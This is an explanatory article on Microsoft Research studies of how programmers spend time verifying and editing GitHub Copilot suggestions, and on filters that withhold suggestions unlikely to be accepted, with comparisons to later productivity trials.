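# Gagan Bansal's studies of programmers using AI code assistants and their costs

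## The tool, the researchers and the study of 21 programmers

An AI code assistant works inside a programmer's editor and suggests code as the programmer types. GitHub Copilot, one of the earliest assistants built on a large language model, became generally available in June 2022 and soon had more than a million users. A correct suggestion saves typing and perhaps a web search, but the programmer still has to read and check it, and code that is nearly right needs repair. Gagan Bansal of Microsoft Research and three co-authors tried to measure how much time programmers spend on this checking and repair, and then to work out when a suggestion is worth showing.

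Hussein Mozannar, the first author of both resulting papers, was a doctoral student at MIT and did part of the work as an intern at Microsoft Research. According to Microsoft, Bansal joined in 2022 after a doctorate at the University of Washington and several summers as an intern under Eric Horvitz and others. Horvitz, the most senior of the four, is Microsoft's Chief Scientific Officer and has long worked on how machines should reason with probabilities and utilities. Adam Fourney studies how people and AI systems work together. Bansal, Mozannar and Fourney went on to build AI agents at Microsoft Research's AI Frontiers lab, which became part of Microsoft AI in September 2026. Because Microsoft owns GitHub, the team had access to Copilot's usage logs, and their employer had a stake in the product.

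The first paper, *Reading Between the Lines* by Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), circulated from October 2022 and appeared in May 2024 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, where it won an Honorable Mention. The second, *When to Show a Suggestion?* by Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), came out in June 2023 and appeared at the AI conference AAAI in February 2024. Both examine when a suggestion (a piece of code the assistant offers in the editor) helps a programmer and when it only adds work. For the first paper, the researchers studied 21 programmers closely. For the second, they used logs from 535 programmers to look for a way to withhold suggestions that would waste time.

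### Copilot in August 2022

Both papers concern Copilot as it stood in August 2022. When the programmer paused while typing, Copilot sent part of the code written so far as a prompt to a language model, which returned a likely continuation, anything from the rest of a line to a whole function. The continuation appeared in the editor as grey text. Pressing tab accepted it. Pressing escape or typing something different rejected it, so a "rejection" in the logs may only mean that the programmer carried on with what they were doing. A keyboard shortcut let the programmer browse up to three alternatives.

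A programmer only had to pause to get a suggestion, and could steer the model by first writing a comment that described the code they wanted.

Copilot ran on OpenAI's Codex model. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, Codex wrote a correct function in a single try 37.7% of the time. Accepting its code unread was risky, and the time people spent checking it reflects that level of accuracy.

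### What the keypress misses

Copilot kept a log of its use, called telemetry. Each time it showed a suggestion, and each time the programmer accepted, rejected or browsed suggestions, it recorded the time, the event and some features of the prompt and the suggestion. Two popular measures come from this log. The acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that programmers accept, and time to accept is how long a suggestion stays on the screen before the programmer accepts it. Mozannar and colleagues cite an earlier survey of more than 2,000 Copilot users, which found that acceptance rates correlated reasonably well with how productive people felt.

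Both measures stop at the keypress, but some programmers press tab to start reading, because accepted code appears in the editor's usual colours instead of grey. Others accept a line because it makes no sense without the lines that follow. Mozannar and colleagues give an example in which Copilot writes a class for logistic regression, a standard statistical method, one line at a time. One line ends in an open bracket, and another calls a method that does not exist yet, so the programmer may accept several lines and then review them together. The log then shows a run of quick acceptances, but the measures don't count the reading and repairs that follow. They also leave out the work before a suggestion appears, when a programmer writes and rewrites a comment to get the code they want.

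Timing whole tasks avoids this problem, because the total includes everything the programmer does. By early 2023 three groups had tried it, with conflicting results. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reported GitHub's trial of 95 freelancers, who had to write a small web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for those without it. That is 55.8% less time, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%, and the averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished. *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) reported on an in-house tool at Google. In a comparison covering more than 10,000 developers, it found a 6% reduction in "coding iteration time", the time between builds and tests. *Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam,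 Zhang and Glassman, 2022) gave short Python tasks to 24 people, all but one of them students, and found no significant difference in time between Copilot and an older completion tool (p = 0.53). Five attempts failed with Copilot and two without it, yet 19 of the 24 preferred Copilot. The tools, tasks and people differed so much that the three results can all be true.

Later studies have found effects between the extremes. Google's randomized trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), estimated that developers were about 21% faster with AI. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those with AI completed 26% more tasks. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different markers of productivity in the literature, of which a single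 study typically uses five. They concluded that assistants can help, but that the evidence supports no simple answer across contexts.

Even in a large trial, total task time cannot show why people finish no sooner with Copilot, if that is the result. The suggestions may have saved no work, or they may have saved ten minutes of typing but added ten minutes of checking.

### Segments and the twelve states

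Mozannar and colleagues studied the time between consecutive events in the log, and they call each such interval a segment. Some segments begin when a suggestion appears and end when the programmer accepts, rejects or browses. During these, the programmer has stopped typing and has not yet acted. The other segments begin with the programmer's action and end when the next suggestion appears, and the programmer may be typing or sitting still during them. The log records when each segment starts and ends to a fraction of a second, but not what the programmer was doing or thinking in between, which the researchers call the latent state.

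The researchers needed a list of activities to label the segments. They drafted one from their own experience with Copilot and built a labelling tool around it. The tool listed the segments of a session on the left and looped the matching piece of screen recording on the right. Below these were a button for each activity, an "IDK" (I don't know) button, and a box for typing in activities missing from the list. The researchers and three other people from their organisation then tried the tool on their own coding sessions. Debugging, looking up documentation and writing documentation were added to the list from what people typed in the box. The last pilot participant had nothing to add, so the researchers treated the list as settled.

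The result is CUPS, short for CodeRec User Programming States. "CodeRec" is the researchers' generic name for a code-recommendation system. Six of the twelve states involve typing.

| State | What the programmer is doing | Typing? |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking/verifying suggestion | Thinking about a shown or accepted suggestion and checking it | No |
| Deferring thought for later | Accepting a suggestion without fully checking it, with a plan to check it afterwards | No |
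| Thinking about new code to write | Working out what code or functionality to write | No |
| Waiting for suggestion | Waiting for the assistant to show something | No |
| Looking up documentation | Consulting an outside source to understand code | No |
| Not thinking | Away from the keyboard, with no thought for suggestion or code | No |
| Writing new functionality | Writing code that does something new | Yes |
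| Editing last suggestion | Changing the last accepted suggestion | Yes |
| Editing written code | Fixing code that the programmer wrote personally | Yes |
| Prompt crafting | Writing a comment or code to obtain a particular suggestion | Yes |
| Writing documentation | Writing comments to document the code | Yes |
| Debugging/testing code | Running or debugging code to check that it works, or writing tests | Yes |

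Verification, the first state in the table, covers checking a suggestion both before and after accepting it. Time to accept leaves out the checking done afterward. Some of the other states differ only in the programmer's intention. A programmer who types a comment may be crafting a prompt or documenting the code, and the two can look identical on a screen.

### The sessions

Each session took about an hour over a video call. The participant connected to a remote Windows machine with the editor Visual Studio Code and Copilot installed, and received one of eight tasks at random, or a different one if the subject was unfamiliar. The tasks included filling in missing values in a data set, writing tests for a function without seeing its code, and building logistic regression from scratch. The instructions came as images so that participants would write their own prompts instead of pasting the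 problem into the editor.

Participants had 20 minutes and used about 12 on average. A researcher then loaded the screen recording and the log into the labelling tool, showed the participant how it worked and explained the twelve states. The participant labelled the session segment by segment, then filled in a questionnaire about the experience.

The 21 participants answered invitations on developer mailing lists at the researchers' company. They were software engineers, researchers and graduate interns, and ten of them had at least six years of professional programming experience. Eleven had never used Copilot and got a short spoken tutorial first. Seven used it more than a few times a week. Nineteen worked in Python, one in C++ and one in JavaScript.

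Copilot showed the participants 1,024 suggestions, and they accepted 34.0% of them, with individual rates ranging from 14.3% to 60.7%. (The introduction to *Reading Between the Lines* gives 1,096, but the task-by-task counts in its supplement add up to 1,024.) The participants produced 3,137 labels, about 149 each. They typed a state of their own only three times, and the researchers could map all three onto existing states. This is decent evidence that the list covers what people do on tasks like these, though participants may also have chosen listed states because pressing a button is easier than naming a new activity.

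They pressed "IDK" another 353 times, mostly because the video was unclear or the segment was too short. Two people accounted for 244 of those presses. The researchers dropped the segments marked "IDK", which made up 6.5% of session time.

### How far to trust the labels

In the closest earlier work, Barke and colleagues watched programmers use Copilot and interpreted their behaviour themselves. Mozannar and colleagues wanted programmers to label their own activity. The case for this is strong because half the states involve no typing. Someone checking a suggestion and someone planning the next function both sit still in front of the same screen. Mozannar and colleagues also argue that self-labelling makes such a study easy to scale, but concede that participants may label inconsistently with one another.

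The labeling also relies on memory, so the researchers kept the tasks short and had people label within minutes of finishing, with the recording in front of them. That is probably enough for someone to recall whether they were writing a test or a comment, but it may not be enough for brief pauses. Dividing the average session by the number of segments gives between four and five seconds per segment, and it is hard to remember whether you spent those seconds reading the grey text or thinking ahead. Participants who have just learned that "verifying" is on the list may also be inclined to use it for any pause with a suggestion on the screen.

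Participants had to give each segment a single label. If they typed at any point in a segment, the label had to be a typing state, so someone who checked a suggestion and then wrote new code was to choose "writing new functionality". If two states of the same kind fitted, they picked the one that had taken longer. Segments vary greatly in length: in the session that the researchers use to illustrate their tool, one lasts 0.16 seconds and another more than 49. Because the typing rule leaves out any checking that comes before typing in the same segment, it would by itself lead the study to understate verification. Any tendency to label every pause "verifying" would overstate it, and the data are not enough to tell which effect is larger.

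Only one person labelled each session, and the researchers do not report testing whether two people would label the same recording the same way. Averaging over all 21 participants can reduce the effect of some individual labelling habits, provided they do not all bias the results in the same direction. It does not help with comparisons between individuals, and comparisons between tasks are weaker still, since no task had more than four participants and only one person did the test-writing task.

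The study's setting also limits its results. The researchers chose the tasks, nobody worked without Copilot for comparison, and more than half of the participants were using it for the first time, so they may have behaved as beginners do. A 20-minute session also could not reveal problems that appear later, such as a security flaw in accepted code, which Mozannar and colleagues list among the things they did not study.

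## Where the programmers' time went

Checking Copilot's suggestions took more of the participants' time than any other activity. Mozannar and colleagues calculated the share of each session spent in each of the twelve states, then averaged the shares over the 21 participants. The last column below converts these averages into minutes and seconds, based on the mean session length of 12.23 minutes. The conversion is approximate because some sessions ran much longer than others.

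| State | Specific to Copilot? | Share of session | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking/verifying suggestion | Yes | 22.4% | 2:44 |
| Editing last suggestion | Yes | 11.90% | 1:27 |
| Prompt crafting | Yes | 11.56% | 1:25 |
| Waiting for suggestion | Yes | 4.20% | 0:31 |
| Deferring thought for later | Yes | 1.39% | 0:10 |
| Writing new functionality | No | 14.05% | 1:43 |
| Debugging/testing code | No | 11.31% | 1:23 |
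| Thinking about new code to write | No | 10.91% | 1:20 |
| Looking up documentation | No | 7.45% | 0:55 |
| Editing written code | No | 4.28% | 0:31 |
| Writing documentation | No | 0.53% | 0:04 |
| Not thinking | No | 0.01% | 0:00 |

Participants spent 34.3% of the session, a little over four minutes, verifying and editing suggestions. Prompt crafting, waiting and deferred thought brought the total for Copilot-related activity to 51.5%, or about 6 minutes and 18 seconds. Participants spent a minute longer verifying Copilot's code than writing new code themselves.

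### Differences between people and tasks

Individual programmers varied widely around these averages. Everyone spent more than 21% of the session on Copilot-related activity, half spent more than 47%, and the standard deviation was 19.3 percentage points. The 21 participants were not a random sample of programmers, but if they had been, the true average would probably lie between 43% and 60%. Verifying was the longest activity for only six people, though it was among the top three for 14, and all but one spent at least a tenth of their time on it.

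Some of the spread seems to come from the tasks, though only one to four people did each one. Verifying was among the three longest activities in six of the eight tasks. The two exceptions both involved data. People filling in missing values spent the most time thinking about what to write (20.6%) and looking things up (16.5%), while those computing correlations spent the most time debugging (21.2%). On a task that called for several simple classes, verifying and prompt crafting together took 56% of the time. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that such boilerplate suits an assistant like Copilot, whereas transforming a data set takes more careful thought.

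Acceptance rates were a poor guide to how much time programmers spent checking suggestions. The two people who built logistic regression accepted 55.4% of suggestions, one of the two highest rates in the study, and the three who extended an existing class accepted 23.9%, but both groups spent about 30% of their time verifying. The logistic regression group spent another 25.6% editing what they had accepted, so checking and repair took more than half their time.

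Programmers with more professional experience accepted fewer suggestions (30.0% against 37.6%), and people who had used Copilot before accepted more (37.6% against 29.3%). With about ten people in each group, either difference could easily be due to chance.

### What followed what

The researchers also counted how often each state led to each other state at the next logged event. They drew the results as a diagram, leaving out cases where a state continued. The most likely move was from writing new functionality to verifying a suggestion, with a probability of 0.59. Prompt crafting and deferred thought each led to verifying with a probability of 0.54. If programmers had moved between the twelve states at random, each of these probabilities would be 0.083.

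That is an easy standard to meet, because verifying was the most common state and would often have come next even if the order were random. The entropy rate describes the overall pattern better by measuring how unpredictable the next state is. It would be 3.58 bits if the sequence were completely random and zero if it followed a fixed routine. The diagram gives 2.24 bits, about as much uncertainty as a choice among five equally likely states, so people's sessions were partly habitual but not fixed.

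One habit was to write some code, look at Copilot's suggestion, and go back to writing. Another was to rewrite a comment several times until Copilot produced the right code. After prompt crafting, the second most likely state was waiting for a suggestion (probability 0.25). Mozannar and colleagues regard this wait as an avoidable delay that a faster Copilot would reduce.

### When programmers accepted

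Participants accepted about a third of all suggestions, but the rate depended heavily on what they were doing while the suggestion was on the screen. They accepted 80% of suggestions when they were verifying them, 12% when they were thinking about new code, and 98% when they were putting off thinking until later.

Some of these acceptance rates follow from the definitions. Programmers can only defer thought about a suggestion by accepting it, so the rate for that state was almost bound to be close to 1. Typing something different counts as a rejection, which lowers the rate in every state that involves typing (it was 0.07 for writing new functionality). The comparison between verifying a suggestion and thinking about new code is more informative, since neither involves typing. But participants chose the labels afterwards, and seeing themselves accept a suggestion may have made them more inclined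 to say they had been verifying it.

Grouping acceptance rates by the programmer's state just before the suggestion appeared largely avoids these problems. The rate was 0.58 when the programmer had been waiting for a suggestion, 0.27 after thinking about new code, and 0.22 after prompt crafting. Programmers who had stopped to wait for Copilot wanted its help, and accepted its suggestions about twice as often as those who were still planning.

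The acceptance rate during prompt crafting depends on whether it is counted per suggestion or per attempt. Copilot showed 234 suggestions while participants were in the middle of writing a prompt, and they accepted 10.7% of them. Mozannar and colleagues then grouped the work into 59 attempts, each running from the start of prompt crafting until the programmer moved on to something unrelated to Copilot. Programmers accepted a suggestion in 81.3% of those attempts. Each attempt averaged about four mid-prompt suggestions, so programmers typically ignored several interruptions but still accepted code. The researchers propose holding suggestions back until the prompt is finished.

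An accepted suggestion could still be wrong. One participant wanted to find the two most strongly correlated features in a data set and asked for the position of the largest correlation "excluding 1". Copilot returned code for the largest values instead of their positions. The participant reworded the comment and accepted the next suggestion, which found the position of the largest number in the whole table. In a correlation table that number is always the 1 on the diagonal, where each feature is correlated with itself, so the code could not answer the question. A screenshot elsewhere in the paper shows the same code followed by the start of a loop, with Copilot suggesting a line that would set the diagonal to zero. The attempt is counted as a success even though the code was fixed only later.

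### Deferred thought

Participants labelled 61 segments as deferred thought, meaning they accepted a suggestion without fully checking it first. They accepted roughly 348 suggestions in all, so this happened in about one acceptance in six. The researchers first guessed that people deferred checking when suggestions were long, but deferred suggestions averaged 76 characters and checked ones 69, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.56).

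When programmers accepted a suggestion and put off checking it, the probability that they later edited it was 0.53, compared with 0.18 when they checked it first. Putting off the check may have let in more errors. But programmers also put it off because some suggestions were visibly unfinished, such as a line ending in an open bracket, and those needed more code whether or not anyone checked them first. The study can't separate these explanations.

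In 53.2% of cases, the programmer checked the code immediately after accepting it. In the rest, the programmer may have checked it later, run it to see if it worked, or never gone back to it, and the published figures do not show how often each happened. Mozannar and colleagues call the postponed checking a verification debt.

Programmers accepted deferred suggestions after a mean of 3.25 seconds on the screen, but that figure excludes any checking they did afterward. When they did check, it took 22.5 seconds on average. Including those checks raises the mean for all deferred suggestions to 15.21 seconds. The median rises less, from 1.99 to 6.48 seconds, because a few very long checks pull up the mean.

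This nearly fivefold increase applies only to deferred suggestions. Programmers went back to 19% of the suggestions they had already checked before accepting, which raised the mean verification time for that group from 3.96 to 7.03 seconds. Multiplying the figures out gives about 35 seconds per session of immediate follow-up checks on deferred suggestions, around a fifth of all verification time. The 22.4% already includes these checks.

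### Why 51.5% is not a net loss

These results don't show how much time Copilot saved or wasted, because nobody did the tasks without it. Some of the Copilot-related activity, which took about half of the programmers' time, replaced other work. A programmer who writes a comment and accepts ten lines spends time on prompting and checking, but doesn't have to type those lines or look up how to write them.

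Assuming the other half of the session would have gone the same way without Copilot, Copilot saved time if the work it replaced would have taken more than 6 minutes and 18 seconds. Participants accepted about 17 suggestions each, so each one had to replace around 23 seconds of work on average for Copilot to break even. Accepted suggestions were roughly 70 characters long and would take about 20 seconds to type at 40 words a minute, plus any time spent working out what to type. Copilot could plausibly have saved time on these tasks, but we can't determine from the data whether it did.

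Seventeen of the 21 participants agreed that they had finished faster with Copilot, and 16 agreed that they had been more productive. Fourteen said it helped them stay in flow and spend less time searching. Six were concerned about the quality of their code.

A later experiment with different people and tasks, *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues, 2025), compared programming with and without the assistant. Ten undergraduates added features to an unfamiliar web application, first without Copilot and then with it. With Copilot they finished 35% faster, and they spent 11% less time writing code by hand and 12% less on web searches. This supports the idea that time with the assistant replaces some writing and searching. But because all ten used Copilot second, some of the gain may have come from practice with the application.

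### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Programmers' feeling that AI makes them faster is weak evidence that it does, as a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers complete 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. Most developers used Cursor, an editor with a chat window and an agent that can change files by itself. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

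METR's researchers also labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and analysed 74 recordings covering 84 hours. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code, reading and searching, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing AI output and being idle. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. The developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and 75% of them said they read every line of its code.

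The 9% is far below the 34.3% that Copilot's users spent on verifying and editing, but it doesn't show that checking had become easier. In 2022, Copilot showed a suggestion every 15 seconds on average without being asked, while METR's developers chose when to ask the AI for help. They also worked on longer tasks in large projects, where testing and administration took up more of their time. Researchers did the labelling, and they could see that someone was reading but not always why.

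Reviewing alone also cannot explain the slowdown. If a task takes 19% longer with AI, and reviewing and waiting make up 13% of the total time, they add at most about 15% to the time the task would have taken without AI. Prompting, idle time or something else would have to account for the rest of the increase.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time AI saves. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Others ran agents in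 the background while doing something else and had trouble estimating how long a task took. AI probably now saves developers time, unlike in early 2025, but how much remains unclear.

Usage records make it possible to estimate time savings without having people work without AI, but the estimates depend on other assumptions. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts from seven staff members using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model estimate how long each piece of work would have taken without AI. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which METR treats as a soft upper bound on the true gain. The method counts a ten-minute window as working time only if the person typed a message in it. Half an hour spent reading the agent's code may therefore add little or no working time, so the estimates could miss much of the checking that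 Mozannar and colleagues set out to measure.

Agents have also changed what people do while the AI works. In 2022, programmers waited briefly for grey text to appear. The developers studied in *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) watched the agent's progress live for 84% of their prompts and reviewed its changes or explanation after 75% of its responses. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen observed ten experienced developers using Copilot's agent on an unfamiliar project. They listed fourteen activities, with watching the agent and reviewing its finished work as separate entries. The groups that most often asked the agent to check its own work spent the least time testing it themselves. One developer passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution.

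In *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025), reviewing still took the most time, an average of 11.73 minutes per task. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), engineers described how they had lost time with coding agents. Of the 67 substantive answers, 49% mentioned wrong or poor output, 21% prompting and steering, and 18% verification. These categories overlap, since someone usually has to check the output to discover that it is wrong.

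## Deciding when to show a suggestion

Programmers spend time checking a suggestion even if they don't use it, so an assistant that shows one at every pause will sometimes take up more of their time than it saves. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar and colleagues worked out when this happens and designed a filter to hide the suggestions programmers are least likely to accept.

### When a suggestion saves time

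Suppose Copilot could show a suggestion. If it doesn't, the programmer writes the code, which takes an expected time W. If it does, the programmer spends time V verifying the suggestion. With probability p they accept it and spend time E editing it. Otherwise they reject it and write the code after all, which takes time R. (W, E and R include any time spent on later suggestions.) Latency, L, counts only if the programmer is waiting for the suggestion to appear. The expected time with the suggestion is therefore

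V + L + pE + (1 − p)R

and the suggestion utility is W minus this sum, or the time that showing the suggestion saves on average. Mozannar and colleagues assume that a rejected suggestion gives no help with the writing that follows, so R equals W. The utility then simplifies to p(R − E) − (V + L), which is positive only if

p > (V + L) / (R − E)

The numerator is the time a programmer spends waiting for and verifying any suggestion, and the denominator is the time an accepted suggestion saves before subtracting the time in the numerator. If a suggestion appears with no latency and takes 4 seconds to verify, and the code would take 30 seconds to write or 10 seconds to edit, the threshold is 4/(30 − 10), or 0.20. With a 25% chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion saves an average of 0.25 × 20 = 5 seconds of work and takes 4 seconds to check, for a net gain of 1 second.

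Participants in the 21-person study often kept checking code after they pressed tab to accept it. If this extra checking takes 8 seconds, accepting a suggestion saves 12 seconds instead of 20, and the threshold rises to 4/12, or 0.33. At a 25% chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion now saves 3 seconds on average but takes up 4, for an average loss of 1 second. Anyone who measured checking time only up to the keypress would wrongly decide to show it.

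The derivation also assumes that programmers either accept or reject each suggestion, which is nearly true, since they browsed alternatives for fewer than 1% of suggestions. And it assumes that editing accepted code takes less time than writing the code after a rejection, which is usually why programmers accept a suggestion.

The assumption that rejected suggestions give no help is less likely to hold. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) gives the example of a suggestion that contains the function a programmer was trying to remember, but with the wrong arguments. The programmer may reject it but no longer need to look up the function. Without this assumption, the threshold becomes (V + L + R − W) / (R − E), which is very sensitive to small changes in writing time. If seeing a rejected suggestion took 3 seconds off the 30 seconds of writing,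 the threshold in the original example would fall from 20% to about 6%. If it broke the programmer's concentration and added 3 seconds, the threshold would rise to about 30%. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that rejected suggestions may be useful, but their method doesn't account for this.

### Predicting acceptance instead of time

Applying the rule directly would require estimates of p, V, E and R for each suggestion. Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict V from the code, the suggestion and the recent session. Their best model explained 13% of the variation in verification time (R² = 0.13), which they considered little better than always guessing the median. Even a perfect prediction would have left out any checking after the keypress. They expected editing and writing times to be even harder to predict. That left p, which they could estimate from the thousands of acceptances and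 rejections in the logs.

The right threshold differs from one suggestion to the next. A long function that takes a minute to check but would save ten minutes of work is worth showing if its chance of acceptance is above 10%. A suggestion that saves only a few keystrokes may not be worth showing even at 50%. Mozannar and colleagues point out that a fixed cutoff won't hide any suggestion worth showing if it lies below the true threshold of every suggestion. But some suggestions take almost no time to check compared with what they save, and a cutoff low enough for those would hide very little.

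Acceptance also depends on the programmer's latent state, which the logs don't record. To see how much this mattered, the researchers returned to the labelled sessions of the 21 participants. They trained one model on telemetry alone and another on telemetry plus the participants' labels, and tested each on a programmer whose data they had left out of training. Adding the labels raised accuracy from 61.9% to 83.6%.

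A working filter could not be expected to gain that much, because participants chose their labels knowing which suggestions they had accepted, and "deferring thought" implied acceptance. The acceptance rates that Mozannar and colleagues published for each state suggest how much the labels reveal about acceptance. Someone could guess from only the label for the time a suggestion was on the screen, choosing "accept" for verifying and deferred thought and "reject" for everything else. They would be right at least 77% of the time in ten of the eleven states with data. The model without labels was also a weak baseline. Participants accepted about a third of suggestions, so always guessing "reject" would have been right roughly 65% of the time, slightly more often than that model.

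A filter also can't rely on programmers to label their activity every few seconds, so it would have to infer what they are doing from telemetry. When Mozannar and colleagues tried this, their model identified the right state 30.8% of the time, compared with 24.9% for always guessing the most common state. They concluded that the model was not accurate enough to use, and suggested collecting more labels, adding video of the screen, or giving programmers a keyboard shortcut to signal what they were doing. If an assistant could identify the state accurately, it could group suggestions for someone who was deferring thought, or give priority to someone who was waiting.

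A developer's intent is still hard to detect. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted and rejected suggestions differed in the developer's habits and the project, but in few features of the immediate situation. This is probably because acceptance depends most on what the developer wants to do next, which the system cannot observe when it generates the suggestion.

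### A filter in two stages

Mozannar and colleagues designed a filter called conditional suggestion display from human feedback (CDHF). It has two stages so that Copilot can skip generating some suggestions.

When the programmer pauses, a first model estimates the chance of acceptance from the code and the recent session, before Copilot generates a suggestion. If the estimate is close enough to 0 or 1, CDHF decides immediately whether to show one. For example, someone who has rejected the last 30 suggestions will probably reject the next. If the estimate is less certain, Copilot generates a suggestion and a second model makes a new estimate from the suggestion's text and length and Copilot's confidence in it. CDHF shows the suggestion only if this estimate reaches a cutoff.

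Relying more on the first model reduces computing and delays, but its decisions are less accurate. The researchers chose the cutoffs to hide as many suggestions as possible while keeping the share of hidden suggestions that programmers had rejected above a set level, such as 95%. This target is based on predicting acceptance and does not measure time. The researchers also recommended a keyboard shortcut for calling up hidden suggestions.

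The researchers tested CDHF on two weeks of logs from 535 Copilot users at Microsoft who wrote Python in their daily work. The logs covered 168,807 suggestions in almost 1,675 hours of coding. The paper gives the acceptance rate as 21.4%, but its counts work out to 19.9%. They used 70% of the data for training, 10% for setting the cutoffs and 20% for testing.

On programmers it had not seen before, the second model reached an AUC of 0.780, meaning that it would rate an accepted suggestion higher than a rejected one 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Including the programmer's identity raised the AUC to 0.795, and leaving out the suggestion lowered it to 0.631. Copilot's confidence and the suggestion's length were the most useful features, and using only those two gave an AUC of 0.71.

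The model's accuracy was 81.1%, barely above the 78.9% from always guessing "reject". But a filter only needs to be accurate about the suggestions it hides, and it can still show the doubtful ones. When the researchers applied the model to the 21 participants' sessions, the suggestions it rated least likely to be accepted included easy cases such as single punctuation marks and mid-word completions, like "agonal()" for someone already typing "diagonal()".

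In the test data, CDHF could hide 25.3% of suggestions, and programmers would have rejected 94.7% of those. Copilot would have skipped generating 12.9%. If saving computation didn't matter, CDHF could hide 52.9% of suggestions, and programmers would have rejected 91.3% of those. If suggestions were hidden at random, programmers would have rejected 77.5% of the hidden ones.

### How many good suggestions the filter hides

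Mozannar and colleagues also estimated how much CDHF would raise the acceptance rate, but their formula contains an error. The table below is recalculated from their published percentages, and only the last row uses the paper's formula.

| Per 100 suggestions | No filter | Hiding 25.3% | Hiding 52.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions still shown | 100 | 74.7 | 47.1 |
| Accepted suggestions lost | 0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
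| Accepted suggestions left | 22.5 | 21.2 | 17.9 |
| Acceptance rate, recalculated | 22.5% | 28.3% | 38.0% |
| Acceptance rate, paper's formula | 22.5% | 29.7% | 45.6% |

The larger cut hides 52.9 of every 100 suggestions shown, and programmers had accepted 8.7% of those hidden. That is 4.6 suggestions, or a fifth of the 22.5 accepted. The paper's formula instead subtracts 4.6% of the 22.5, which removes only about one suggestion. The same mistake affects the smaller cut, where the acceptance rate should rise by 5.8 percentage points, not the published 7.2. Mozannar and colleagues wrote that they expected the 45.6% acceptance rate they reported for the larger cut to be an overestimate.

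Losing a fifth of accepted suggestions could still be worthwhile. If each suggestion takes 4 seconds to verify, the larger cut saves time overall as long as the wrongly hidden suggestions would have saved an average of less than about 46 seconds of writing, after subtracting editing time. For the smaller cut, the limit is about 75 seconds. A few long, useful functions among the hidden suggestions could push the average above these limits. The test can't determine whether either cut saves time overall, because the logs don't record how long the code would have taken to write without Copilot.

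The test also assumes that hiding one suggestion leaves the rest of the session unchanged. Mozannar and colleagues call for a user study of whether CDHF makes programmers more productive. They also warn that the filter could make programming worse if its training data doesn't cover the kind of work someone does.

### Filters in use

Copilot already had a simple filter in 2022. In *copilot internals*, Parth Thakkar examined the editor extension's code and found a small model that scored each prompt using 11 features, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, the extension did not request a suggestion.

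Mozannar and colleagues write that Copilot adopted a minimal version of CDHF after they presented their work to GitHub. They cite a GitHub post, which they date to February 2023, reporting that a lightweight model running in the editor had cut unwanted suggestions by 4.5% and that an improved version had shipped in January. A later update, announced in GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding*, gave the filter more information about the programmer's context and habits. The acceptance rate rose by 6% in relative terms, but the update also introduced a faster language model, so the filter may not account for the whole increase.

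Cursor, a competing editor, built the decision into the model that writes the suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants to show only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. During training, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. Its expected reward for showing a suggestion is

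0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. This has the same form as the suggestion utility, with rewards in place of seconds. The actual reward also takes account of the suggestion's size.

The model that Cursor released in 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions probably hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). That is a better trade-off than CDHF's larger cut in suggestions, though Cursor was retraining the model as well as withholding suggestions. Cursor also gathered new user data every 1.5 to 2 hours during training, so its model learned from reactions to its own latest suggestions, while CDHF learned only from old logs.

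Acceptance rose much more in a small deployment at a Russian university, where nine people used the assistant regularly. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, described a filter that used only behaviour such as typing speed, pauses and recent acceptances, not the code. Before the filter was introduced, users accepted 18.4% of suggestions. Afterwards, it blocked 768 of 2,190 requests, and users accepted 34.2% of the remaining suggestions.

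The filter alone cannot explain this increase. Even if users would have rejected every blocked suggestion, removing 35% of suggestions would have raised the acceptance rate from 18.4% to only about 28%. The researchers compared two periods without randomly assigning users to the filter, so users may have become more familiar with the assistant or moved on to tasks that suited it better. Fewer interruptions may also have made them more willing to read the remaining suggestions.

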